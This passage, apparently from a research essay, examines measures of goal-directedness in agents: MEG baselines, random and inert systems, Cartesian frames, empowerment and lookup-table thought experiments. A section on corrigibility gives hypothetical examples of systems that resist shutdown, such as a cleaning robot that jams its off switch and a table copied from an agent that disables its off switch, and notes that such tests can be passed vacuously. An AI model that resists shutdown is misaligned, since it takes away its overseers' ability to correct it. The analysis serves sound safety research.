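Ordinary success rates have no fixed chance level either. Arghal and colleagues counted any optimal move as correct, so a uniformly random policy would score 25% in their mazes but could score 50% on an open floor, where two of the four moves are often optimal. They also recorded how often the model reached the goal. That rate means little without a limit on the number of steps, because a random walk on a finite grid always reaches the goal eventually if every square is reachable.

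The zero point of the scale can also be set above chance. Yudkowsky noted that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, which moves zero from random noise up to a base level of intelligence. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) focuses more on the top of the scale. It estimates a model's capabilities from subtasks and measures how fully the model uses them. By that standard, a mouse that can't smell cheese and moves at random may be making full use of its capabilities.

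*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces random selection with a default distribution, which describes what would probably happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. One commenter objected that finding this distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, but a measure can reflect that only if someone has already worked out how likely a taco was in each place.

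### Why MEG gives the coin-tossing mouse 0

MEG subtracts the score of a blind guess as a baseline. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the uniformly random policy always scores 0.

Suppose the mouse has *n* actions and picks each with probability 1/*n*. A model that gives them probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>n</sub> has an average log-probability of

(1/*n*)(log *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>n</sub>) ≤ log((*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>)/*n*) = log(1/*n*)

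The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so an average of logs is never more than the log of the average. The right-hand side is what a blind guess gets, so no model can do better than that. The uniform policy does exactly as well, and it is always in the comparison set because it is the most random policy of all and therefore the most random at its own level of utility. The best score is therefore 0. If the mouse makes several decisions, the same argument applies to each, so the total is also 0.

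The proof doesn't depend on the mouse's goal, so choosing a goal after seeing the behaviour doesn't raise the coin-tossing mouse's score, although it gave the mouse that always goes left a perfect one.

The result depends on how the researcher lists the actions. Suppose two paths lead left and one leads right. A uniformly random mouse goes left two times in three. A mouse that tosses a fair coin to choose a side, then picks at random between the two paths if the side is left, is not uniform over the three paths, and it scores about 0.06 for the goal of being on the right.

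### Adding randomness in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues also tested partly random policies in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 squares by 10. The agent starts in the top left corner, and its task is to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square further up than its action would. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

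The policies were ε-greedy, meaning they chose a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise. The researchers scored each policy twice, once for the actual reward and once for the utility function over squares that was the best fit to the behaviour a small neural network could find.

| ε | Actual reward | Best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
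| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards 0, as they should, but the score for the actual reward falls surprisingly fast. At ε = 0.5 it is less than a tenth of what it was at 0.1, though the agent still takes the best action more than half the time. In a second experiment, a fully optimal policy for a goal of one square scored 37.8, so even 10% randomness seems to lower the score a great deal. This is probably because MEG's model agents make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than minor ones, whereas an ε-greedy agent is as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. The score of 2.4 at ε = 0.1 therefore doesn't mean the agent is barely goal-directed, since it heads for the goal at least nine steps in ten.

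The small rise at 0.9 may have a similar cause. MEG doesn't distinguish doing better than chance from doing worse, and an agent that mostly moves at random but otherwise heads for a goal beside a cliff could do slightly worse than one that always moves at random.

In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues also tested luck more directly by enlarging the goal from one square to four and scoring the optimal policy each time. The score for the actual reward went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. More policies succeed when the goal is bigger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

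### A policy drawn by lot

Testing a definition on a random policy can also mean drawing a deterministic policy at random and keeping it, and MEG gives a very different result on that test. Of the mouse's four deterministic policies, "towards" and "away" each score the maximum of 0.69 for getting the cheese, and the two constant policies score 0. A randomly drawn policy therefore has an even chance of getting the maximum score, and the average score is 0.35.

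This is mostly an effect of the maze being so small. Suppose the mouse can smell *k* equally likely scents, each of which tells it where the cheese is, and somebody tosses a coin for each scent to decide whether the mouse will respond by going towards the cheese or away. If it goes towards the cheese for a fraction *q* of the scents, its score is

log 2 + *q* log *q* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*) ≈ 2(*q* − ½)<sup>2</sup>

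The approximation is good when *q* is near ½. The average value of (*q* − ½)<sup>2</sup> over *k* coin tosses is 1/(4*k*), so the average score is roughly 1/(2*k*).

| Scents (*k*) | Chance of a perfect score | Average score | 1/(2*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| 100 | almost none | 0.005 | 0.005 |

A test on one randomly drawn policy in the two-scent maze could suggest that MEG is broken or that it works perfectly, depending on the draw. With a hundred scents, almost any draw gives nearly the same result as the uniformly random policy.

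The same figures apply to a uniformly random mouse if a researcher estimates its score from *k* trials instead of calculating it from the policy. After a single trial the estimate is always 0.69, because some model fits one move perfectly. After ten trials it averages 0.053, although the true score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues describe the estimate from observed runs as unbiased, which is true for any one model, but picking the best-fitting model after seeing the runs pushes the estimate up.

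Half of the perfect scores in the maze go to a mouse that runs away from the cheese, because MEG is unsigned and counts fleeing the cheese as much as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance was an accident, and never getting the cheese is as unlikely as always getting it. They also offer an optional correction that makes the score negative if the policy does worse than the uniformly random one. With this correction, "away" scores −0.69, and a randomly drawn policy scores 0 on average, however many scents there are. The correction matters only when the researcher has named the goal in advance. If the goal could be anything to do with cheese, "away" rightly gets the full score for avoiding it.

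Xu and Rivera use the randomly drawn policy as the baseline. They use it in the same kind of probability ratio that gave the mouse's four deterministic policies scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0. A randomly drawn policy averages exactly 1, the neutral value, on any such ratio because the probabilities in the numerator add up to 1.

They worry that this baseline is too easy to beat. If a classifier can tell purposeful policies from randomly drawn ones almost perfectly, every purposeful policy gets an extreme score and the measure can't rank them. They suggest using a series of baselines, each a little more purposeful than the last.

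Xu and Rivera's attempt to spoil a good policy with randomness was less successful than the one in CliffWorld. They trained policies for a taxi game with 500 states, then randomly switched 70 to 80 of the actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers gave the spoiled policies roughly the same score as the originals. The classifiers had evidently learned to distinguish their training examples by something other than whether the taxi reached its destination.

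### Randomising on purpose

An agent with a clear goal sometimes follows a uniformly random policy. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) gives the example of a penalty kick in football. The kicker wants to shoot to the side the goalie doesn't choose, and if each tries to outguess the other, their reasoning never ends. The only stable pair of strategies is for both to pick left or right with equal probability. The kicker's MEG with respect to scoring is then 0, even though the kicker badly wants to score.

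Every kicker has an expected score of 0 against such a goalie, including one who always shoots left, because the goalie guesses correctly half the time whatever the kicker does.

Random policies arguably deserve no credit for randomising. The expected utility of a mixture of actions is the weighted average of their expected utilities, so a mixture can never beat the best action in it. If you think your opponent at rock-paper-scissors is even slightly more likely to play rock, your best move is paper. Icard attributes this argument to Bayesian decision theory.

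Icard replies that the argument fails for agents with limited memory. For example, suppose a driver will meet 35 stop signs at empty junctions. Each junction has a 10% chance of hiding a patrol officer, who will fine the driver 20 for not stopping. Stopping wears out the car, and *K* stops cost 1.1<sup>K</sup> in total. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip three, for an expected cost of about 27.1, but a driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow it. Always stopping costs 28.1, and never stopping has an expected cost of 70. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of about 27.4, so this driver does better by randomising than by following either fixed rule.

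Another of Icard's examples, based on work by Hellman and Cover, is a machine with two internal states that has to guess whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. The best deterministic machine guesses 99% until it sees a tail, then guesses 90% forever. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses but hardly better than chance after 500. A machine that occasionally switches back at random when it sees heads is right at least 77% of the time. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, similarly noted that a random search for a number with some property doesn't need a record of the numbers already tried, though it may try some numbers twice.

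MEG gives 0 only to policies with the same expected utility as uniform play. The forgetful driver scores above 0, because tossing a fair coin at every sign would incur a penalty of about 40.5. MEG therefore handles these systems better than a definition that treated every random choice as a mistake, which would underrate all of them.

For the penalty kicker, a score of 0 is defensible if it means that the kicks provide no evidence that the kicker is pursuing a goal. Changing the goalie's behaviour would provide some evidence. If the goalie started diving left every time, a kicker who had been randomising to beat the goalie would soon shoot right, while one who was just tossing a coin would keep doing so.

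### Dice and the digits of pi

Turing also pointed out that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because the machine could be basing its choices on the digits of π. Suppose a mouse goes left when the next digit is odd and right when it is even. The mouse is deterministic, but it looks like a coin-tossing mouse to anyone who doesn't recognise the digits.

The difference hardly matters for the goal of getting the cheese, because the digits have nothing to do with where the cheese is. Over a long run, the mouse goes towards it about half the time and scores close to 0. But if the researcher allows goals about the mouse's own moves, the mouse that follows π gets the maximum score for the goal "follow the digits of π", while a genuinely random mouse still gets 0. The theorem of McGregor and colleagues also separates the two, since only deterministic policies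 can be uniquely optimal. So if a definition gives a different answer when someone replaces a die with a pseudorandom generator, it probably allows goals that refer to actions.

An agent that randomises on purpose needs a source that is random enough for the task. Icard notes that fooling an adversary requires unpredictability, whereas assigning patients in a medical trial requires a lack of correlation with their traits. A penalty kicker could use the digits of π to choose where to shoot, and this would work well until the goalkeeper worked out the method.

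A random outcome can also be mistaken for an intended one. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that a random-looking string of 30 coin tosses wasn't exactly what some mind wanted. If it was, the string scores 30 bits, because random selection would produce it only once in about a billion tries. He answers that positing such a mind is justified only if it shortens the total description of what happened. Here it doesn't, because describing a wish for that particular string takes about as many bits as describing the string itself.

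Without a penalty of this kind, a random policy scores as high as the most capable agent, and subtracting a baseline from both scores won't separate them. When a random policy scores above zero but below a capable agent, like the mouse that scores half a bit, it is usually just because nobody subtracted the score expected by chance.

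## Systems with no actions

Subtracting the score expected by chance makes sense only if the system could have done better or worse than chance. A stone whose only action is to stay where it is has only one policy. That policy is constant, uniformly random, the best available and the worst available, so the stone can't do better or worse than chance.

A researcher may require a measure of goal-directedness to be lowest for random play and highest for optimal play. For the stone, these are the same policy, so the lowest and highest scores must be equal. If the researcher requires optimal play to score strictly higher, no measure can satisfy the requirement for the stone.

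### One available action

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's MEG is at most the sum, over its decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. The stone has only one action, and log 1 is 0, so its MEG must be 0. MacDermott and colleagues also note that larger decision problems leave more room for evidence of a goal. The stone's situation leaves no room for such evidence, so 0 is a reasonable score.

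But a hungry mouse stuck in a narrow tube with cheese in front of it also scores 0. If someone opens the tube, the mouse will run to the cheese, but a stone will stay where it is. Rajcic and Søgaard ask that a measure distinguish being directed at a goal from being able to reach it, which no behavioural measure can do while the mouse is stuck.

Raw success rates err in the other direction, giving a stone a perfect score because its only available move is always optimal. A stone would also score perfectly on a second measure that Arghal and colleagues used, the divergence between a model's policy and the optimal one. Ordinary systems sometimes have only one action too. A chess player with only one legal move on 8 of its 40 turns makes the best move at least 20% of the time, even if it plays at random. MEG avoids this problem because each forced move adds log 1, which is zero, to the total.

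Dividing by the maximum creates a different problem. A researcher might want to report MEG as a fraction of its highest possible value, so that scores from small and large mazes are comparable. For the stone, that fraction is 0/0. The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* has the same weakness:

GD = (*R* − *R*<sub>random</sub>) / (*R*<sub>best</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>)

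*R* is the system's average performance, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the average for uniformly random actions, and *R*<sub>best</sub> is the highest average that a system with the same capabilities could achieve. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for capability in this way could handle the stone. But the stone's three averages are equal, so the formula gives no answer. It also gives no answer for a mouse that can't smell cheese, because the best the mouse can do is no better than chance.

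A task in that paper shows how this could happen in a real test. The model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five blocks whose heights are drawn uniformly from 5 to 10 cm. With three blocks, a perfect builder would average 16.25 cm and a random one 15 cm. With only two blocks to choose from, every tower it could build would be the same height, and the score would be 0/0.

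The formula becomes unreliable before it breaks down completely. If the three blocks were all between 7.4 and 7.6 cm, the gap between perfect and random building would shrink to 0.05 cm. An error of 0.05 cm in the model's average would move its score by a whole point, the full distance between random building and full use of its capabilities. Anyone using a normalised measure should therefore report the denominator as well as the score.

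### Actions that change nothing

A mouse in a grid without cheese can move, but none of its moves affects whether it eats. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 whenever a system's decisions have no causal influence on the utility function. Every policy then has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility is the uniform one, so it is the only model in the comparison set. It predicts the system's decisions exactly as well as guessing uniformly at random, so MEG is 0.

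Rajcic and Søgaard point out that, without cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. A measure based only on how well the cheese-seeking hypothesis fits would therefore classify the wandering mouse as a cheese-seeker. MEG does not, because it subtracts the score of a blind guess, and the hypothesis predicts no better than that.

Rajcic and Søgaard add in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score in this case. All behaviours are therefore equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese, which they distinguish from the mouse not being goal-directed. A score of 0 is evidence about the mouse only if it could have scored higher, as when the maximum is 0.69. Here every behaviour scores 0 because of the grid.

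In the paper's black hole example, the mouse is swallowed whichever way it moves. If the two moves lead to different places first, the mouse's decision has a causal path to the outcome, so the proposition doesn't apply. But MEG is still 0 for the goal of reaching the black hole, because the proof only requires every policy to have the same expected utility, and they all do. The choice of model matters only if the researcher adds the mouse's route to the target variables, which would again give the maximum score to a mouse that always goes left.

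### A gap in the agent formula

The calculation in *Agents and Devices*, which compares how well an observer predicts a system as an agent and as a device, gives a more surprising result for the stone. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent makes a mistake with probability ε. If *n* actions are available and *k* of them are equally good and better than the rest, the agent's probability for each action is

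(1 − ε)/*k* if the action is one of the best

ε/(*n* − *k*) if it isn't

These probabilities normally add up to 1. But if every action is one of the best, they add up to only 1 − ε, because the second line, which gives the remaining ε to the other actions, never applies.

The stone's only action is always one of the best, so the probability of *T* steps of staying put is (1 − ε)<sup>T</sup>. Averaging over every value of ε from 0 to 1, as Orseau and colleagues do, gives

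*M*<sub>agent</sub> = 1/(*T* + 1)

Their device formula gives the same *T* steps a probability of 1, because a table with one possible action can't be wrong. Starting from even odds, the observer gets

P(agent) = [1/(*T* + 1)] / [1 + 1/(*T* + 1)] = 1/(*T* + 2)

| Steps watched | P(agent), published formula | P(agent), if the probabilities added up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 8% | 50% |
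| 100 | 1% | 50% |

The observer has no evidence that a stone is a device, even though most people would accept that conclusion. Both descriptions predict with certainty that the stone will stay put, so watching it should not change the odds. The observer's growing confidence that the stone is a device comes entirely from the missing probability.

Orseau and colleagues say in a footnote that they slightly changed the usual rule for agents that make mistakes so that they could average over ε. Under the usual rule, an agent that errs picks at random from all the actions, including the best ones, and the probabilities always add up to 1.

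The gap also appears whenever a system has several actions that are all equally good. One example is the goal that values every outcome equally, which raised P(agent) for the 100 random moves to about 0.8 when the probabilities added up to 1. Under the published formula, the same goal would lose a factor of 101, and P(agent) would rise only from 0.08 to about 0.10. The gap therefore partly hides the method's weakness with indifferent goals. It probably had little effect on the published experiments, in which some moves nearly always led towards a given balloon and others didn't.

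Making the probabilities add up to 1 doesn't fully fix the problem. Suppose the yellow triangle is walled into a single square of the gridworld. It can't reach any balloon, so all four moves are equally good for every goal, and the agent description gives each a probability of 1/4. If the triangle pushes against its walls at random, no description can predict it better on average, and the observer will tend to classify it as an agent. To avoid this, the observer could ignore steps where no move serves any goal better than another. The stone and the walled-in triangle would then both stay at 50%.

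### An empty set of actions

A researcher can also describe a stone as having no actions, not even "stay". Any statement that begins "for every available action" is then true, because no action can make it false, while any statement that begins "there is an available action" is false. Whether the stone counts as an agent, or as aligned, can therefore depend on how the definition phrases a condition.

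Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe a theory in which this matters, because it starts from the idea that an agent can freely choose from a set of options. A Cartesian frame is a table. Each row is an option for the agent, each column is a possible state of the environment, and each cell is the world that results. Scott Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses the table to define what an agent can do about a property *S* of the world:

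- The agent can **ensure** *S* if there is a row in which every world has *S*.
- It can **prevent** *S* if there is a row in which no world has *S*.
- It **controls** *S* if it can do both.
- It can **observe** *S* if, for every two rows *a* and *b*, there is a row that matches *a* in worlds with *S* and *b* in worlds without it.

The last definition treats observing something as being able to make one's choice depend on it. A stone whose only option is "stay" correctly counts as controlling nothing, but it also counts as observing everything, because the only pair of options to check is "stay" and "stay", and "stay" matches both. Garrabrant admits that this looks bizarre but defends it by arguing that the theory is about choices, so the closest thing to an input is whatever an agent can condition its choices on. That is reasonable within the theory, but if a definition of agency used this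 condition to test whether a system perceives its surroundings, every stone would pass.

If the table has no rows, the agent still observes everything, since there are no pairs of rows to check. But it can't ensure anything, not even that something happens, because it has no row that would ensure it. The page *Cartesian Frames Definitions* lists several definitions of observability from the same theory, and two of them include a separate clause for the agent with no options. Conditions that agree for ordinary agents can easily disagree when the set of options is empty.

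Garrabrant still has a good reason to keep the empty agent, which works like zero in addition. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the sum of two agents can choose any option that either of them has, so adding an agent with no options and a single environment state changes nothing. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, appears to require at least two actions, which would exclude systems such as stones.

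Counting actions doesn't exclude every system that has no real choice, because some actions may be duplicates. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two options as the same if they lead to the same world in every state of the environment, and they delete the duplicate row from the table. For a mouse in a grid without cheese, all the rows are identical if the worlds record only whether the mouse eats, so deleting duplicates leaves one row, as for the stone. If the worlds also record where the mouse ends up, the rows differ and the mouse keeps its options. A rule requiring at least two actions should therefore apply after duplicates are deleted, and should state what the worlds record.

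Empowerment turns this into a number. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors detect later:

max<sub>p(a)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*′)

Here *I* is the mutual information, or how much the action *A* reveals about the later sensor reading *S*′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. With only one possible action, knowing the action reveals nothing, so empowerment is 0. In a deterministic world, the capacity is log<sub>2</sub> of the number of distinguishable trajectories, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes for its examples. One action gives one trajectory, and log<sub>2</sub> 1 is 0. If the set of actions is empty, there is nothing to maximise over, so a researcher has to set the value by convention. Zero is the natural choice, since the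 stone still has no influence on what happens.

Duplicate actions don't raise empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent whose 100 actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is 0. If one action then starts to have a different effect, empowerment rises to log 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the agent can now choose between two effects. Mutual information under uniformly random actions would be less than 0.06 nats, because a random agent would rarely pick the action that differs.

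Empowerment depends on what a system could do rather than what it does. It can therefore distinguish a stone from a robot that never moves its working arms, although the two behave identically. It can't show whether either has a goal.

### A rock that never resists shutdown

Suppose a researcher defines a safe system as one that never resists shutdown. A rock meets this definition. One colleague might accept that, while another might object that the definition can't be what AI developers are looking for, because a rock is useless.

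The first colleague is asking whether everything that meets the definition is safe, while the second is asking whether meeting it is enough to make a system worth building. The rock is safe but not worth building, so the researcher can accept both verdicts without changing the definition, as long as nobody presents it as a full specification for an AI system.

A system with no actions, such as a rock, is safe only where doing nothing is safe. An autopilot that does nothing never resists shutdown, for example, but it isn't safe in a plane that is already flying.

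In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues ask more of a corrigible system than a lack of resistance. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers, and preserve their ability to correct it even as it creates new subsystems. The only requirements a rock meets are those that just forbid something. It tolerates everything, deceives nobody and creates no subsystems, but if the off switch breaks, it neither repairs the switch nor reports the fault.

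They also analyse a more limited problem, in which a system has a shutdown button and a utility function for its normal work. The system should do its work until someone presses the button, then shut down, and it should have no reason to prevent or cause the press. A rock would come close to meeting these requirements, but it doesn't do the work. None of the proposals they examined met all their conditions.

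The requirement to do the work is a competence condition, and stating it separately lets the researcher record both verdicts:

| System | Never resists shutdown | Does its work until shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | yes | no |
| Cleaning robot that never moves | yes | no |
| Cleaning robot that cleans but jams its off switch | no | yes |
| Cleaning robot that cleans and stops when told | yes | yes |

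Averaging the two columns would lose this information, because the rock and the robot that jams its off switch would get the same score.

The competence condition also needs a suitable baseline. If the robot's task is to avoid breaking vases, a rock will do better than a robot that moves at random, because the rock will break none. To exclude inert systems, a researcher should therefore require the robot to do better than an inert system, and choose a task for which that is possible.

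Neither column distinguishes a system that can't resist from one that could but doesn't. In a Cartesian frame, the rock has no row in which shutdown fails, while a cleaning robot that can reach its off switch has such a row but may choose another. The difference matters when developers treat a passed test as evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere. A robot that never had a chance to resist passes vacuously, like the hardware design that acknowledges every request because no request can occur.

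A test of corrigibility should therefore give the system a way to resist and a task that resisting would help it finish. A developer deploying the robot outside the test still has good reason to put the off switch out of its reach.

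## Lookup tables

A lookup table can have every action that an agent has and take the right one every time. A two-line table can copy the mouse that goes towards the cheese. In principle, a larger table could copy anything with a finite number of possible inputs, and people disagree about whether the copy would be an agent.

The best-known example is Blockhead, the conversation machine in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argued that replying sensibly to anything anyone types doesn't make a machine intelligent, and that this one "has the intelligence of a toaster". He imagined a large team listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies all make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine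 keeps only the conversations that match everything so far, and picks again. In a tidier version, the team writes one reply to each thing the judge could say first, perhaps based on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, then one reply to each possible response, and so on, forming a tree of conversations.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines replacing a person's whole brain with a giant lookup table (GLUT) that stores the person's movements for every possible sequence of sense inputs. The body would still write philosophy papers about consciousness, although the table only matches inputs to stored outputs. Yudkowsky asks whether this system is conscious rather than whether it is an agent, but much of the argument applies to both questions.

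### Why the copy gets the same score

Take any deterministic system *S* that can meet only finitely many histories. Build a table *T* by running *S* on every history *h* and writing down the action it takes. Then

π<sub>T</sub>(*h*) = π<sub>S</sub>(*h*) for every *h*, so π<sub>T</sub> = π<sub>S</sub>

A behavioural definition is a function *F* of the policy alone, so

*F*(π<sub>T</sub>) = *F*(π<sub>S</sub>)

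If *S* sometimes acts at random, the table can store probabilities instead of actions, with a die to pick the action, and the proof is the same. For example, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG from the policy alone, so the card with the "towards" rule scores 0.69, the same as the mouse.

The proof assumes only that *F* is behavioural, so every behavioural definition, however good or vacuous, gives the table and the original the same score. Equal scores are therefore no evidence that a definition is vacuous, which makes this test different from applying the definition to a stone or a twitching machine. A researcher can use the table to learn whether her definition is behavioural. If the scores differ, the definition depends on something besides the policy, such as the system's workings or its origin.

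Giving the two systems different scores is also weak evidence that a definition is good. The definition "an agent is anything except a lookup table" separates them perfectly, but it counts every stone as an agent.

Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence gives the table and the original the same score, even though it sounds structural because it refers to the length of a program. It uses the shortest program that would produce the policy, not the program the system is actually running. A definition that used the length of the actual program could tell the two systems apart.

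The proof also requires the table to copy everything the definition treats as behaviour. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. A judge who noticed that every reply arrived at the same speed would soon identify the machine. McDermott therefore has the table store a time with each character.

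### How many entries a table needs

If each observation has two possible values, there are 2 histories of length one, 4 of length two, and so on. A table for ten observations needs

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2<sup>10</sup> = 2<sup>11</sup> − 2 = 2,046 entries

An eleventh observation would double this to 4,094. The number grows much faster for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>94</sup>, histories of 20 words.

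| What the table covers | Entries |
|---|---|
| One trial in the cheese maze | 2 |
| Ten trials in the cheese maze | 2,046 |
| 20 tokens from a 50,000-word vocabulary | about 10<sup>94</sup> |
| 20 remarks of ten words each in Basic English, which has 850 words | 7.6 × 10<sup>585</sup> |
| 100 sentences of 20 words each | 10<sup>1500</sup> |

The figure for Basic English comes from Yudkowsky and the last one from Block, who bases it on what he calls an utterly arbitrary guess that 10<sup>15</sup> sentences of that length make sense.

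Both figures count what both sides say, but the table needs to list only the judge's side because, as McDermott notes, what the judge has typed already determines the machine's replies. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, Block's 10<sup>1500</sup> falls to about 10<sup>750</sup>. That is still far more than anyone could store, but this objection doesn't affect the proof. Block replied that a claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold for every possible machine, including machines too big for the universe.

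### The table as an optimised program

The best argument for counting the table comes from McDermott, who was writing about intelligence. Suppose scientists write an intelligent program that models a human mind. Programmers often make a program faster by working out some of its answers in advance and storing them. If they did this automatically for every possible input, they would end up with the giant table. Nobody would have had to think up the replies, so Block would be wrong to credit the table's cleverness to its programmers. McDermott concludes that the table might be an optimised version of an intelligent program, equally intelligent but able to run for only an hour.

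Suppose a mouse's program remembers where the cheese was on earlier trials and plans its next move. An engineer replaces the calculation for each history with its stored answer, one history at a time. After 2,046 replacements only a table is left, and the mouse's behaviour has never changed. Anyone who says that the program was an agent and the table isn't has to explain how agency was lost along the way, and it would be odd if any single replacement had destroyed it.

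McDermott claims only that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table thinks. The argument also has a gap, because somebody had to run the original program, which does the planning, on every history to fill in the table. A critic can say that the optimisation moved all the thinking to that earlier time and left none in the table. Someone who treats agency as a matter of degree can say that each replacement removed a little of it.

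For some purposes it doesn't matter who is right. A table copied from an agent that disables its off switch will disable its own off switch on the same occasions. If a researcher wants a definition that identifies which systems will cause harm in situations the table covers, the definition should give the agent and the table the same score.

### Judging the table by how it works

Block thought that people already distinguish performance from intelligence. In one of his examples, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second against one and first against the other and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Anyone who learned this would stop thinking of Jones as a chess genius, although none of the moves had changed.

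Block thinks, as he says in a footnote, that a lookup table formed by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as the original, because its internal processing is so elementary. Such a table would borrow intelligence from nobody, so he rejects the idea that Jones and the original table lack intelligence because they borrow it.

Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies doesn't count as thinking. He would accept Martians as thinkers even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. Likewise, someone can deny that the table is an agent without being able to say what structure all agents share, just as one can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

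In 2019 the agent foundations researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. A giant lookup table is the obvious reason to answer no. Alex Altair tried to make the question precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). His working idea of agent structure has three parts: a model of the world that improves with observations, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that selects among those results.

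The proposal is to run every policy in a wide range of environments, keep the ones that perform well, and ask how much agent structure they must have. A lookup table that copies a good policy would also be kept. Altair gives tables a structure score of zero and suggests excluding them by limiting the length of a policy's description, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations. Too strict a limit would also exclude real agents. Ideally, the least agent structure a system could have could then be calculated from its description length, its performance and how long it had run.

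This is only a plan for a theorem. Altair says that it isn't even a conjecture yet, because most of the terms are undefined, and that a disproof would be as exciting as a proof.

Dennett had proposed something similar to the length limit in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper. His amended definition made intelligence the capacity to reply sensibly without exponential growth in the amount of searching. Block answered that this definition is no longer purely behavioural, because it puts a condition on how the machine works inside. He also asked whether the machine must avoid exponential growth altogether or only delay it for long enough. If delaying it is enough, a table might pass a short test. Otherwise, people might fail, since human thinking may also work only because the problems are small enough.

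A length limit has the same problem with short tests. The card with the "towards" rule has two lines, and a program with a planner is unlikely to be shorter, so any limit that allowed the planner would also allow the card.

Block also imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. Its program doesn't get longer as the conversation goes on, so it could meet a length limit that no lookup table could. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, though he admits his case is incomplete. Many people would disagree, because the simulation, unlike the table, contains something corresponding to each step of your thinking.

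### Who wrote the table

A different answer gives the credit to whatever produced the table. Yudkowsky reaches it with a game he calls "Follow-The-Improbability". A table that produces humanlike conversation is extraordinarily unlikely, so one should ask where it came from. If someone computed it from a description of a brain, the table resembles a mobile phone, which emits speech about consciousness because a conscious person is at the other end.

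If a philosopher says that the table came from a random process, something had to select it from all the tables that produce nonsense, and whatever selected it deserves the credit for its sensible output. If the philosopher insists that it was pure luck, the improbability comes from the philosopher's choice to describe this table rather than another. Garrabrant's question allows for the same possibilities. The longer form of his conjecture is that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be an agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention.

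The argument gets stronger as the table gets bigger. If someone filled in the 2,046 entries for ten trials by tossing a coin, the chance of matching a particular mouse exactly would be about 1 in 10<sup>616</sup>, so a table that does match needs an explanation. The card with the "towards" rule has only two entries. One in four cards filled in by coin toss would have the same rule, so the card's existence is no evidence that anybody designed it.

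Yudkowsky also considers a table that someone really did pull out of the bin by chance. He thinks it wouldn't be conscious, because consciousness requires more than inputs and outputs. Unlike his earlier argument, this one doesn't rely on the table's history.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, also look beyond the system itself. By their definition, an agent would change its policy if its actions started to have different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that chooses right therefore eats with probability

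0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If somebody changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that knows about the change will choose left and still eat 70% of the time. A card that says "right" will now be correct only 30% of the time. Only the mouse adapts to the change, so only the mouse is an agent. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent either, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

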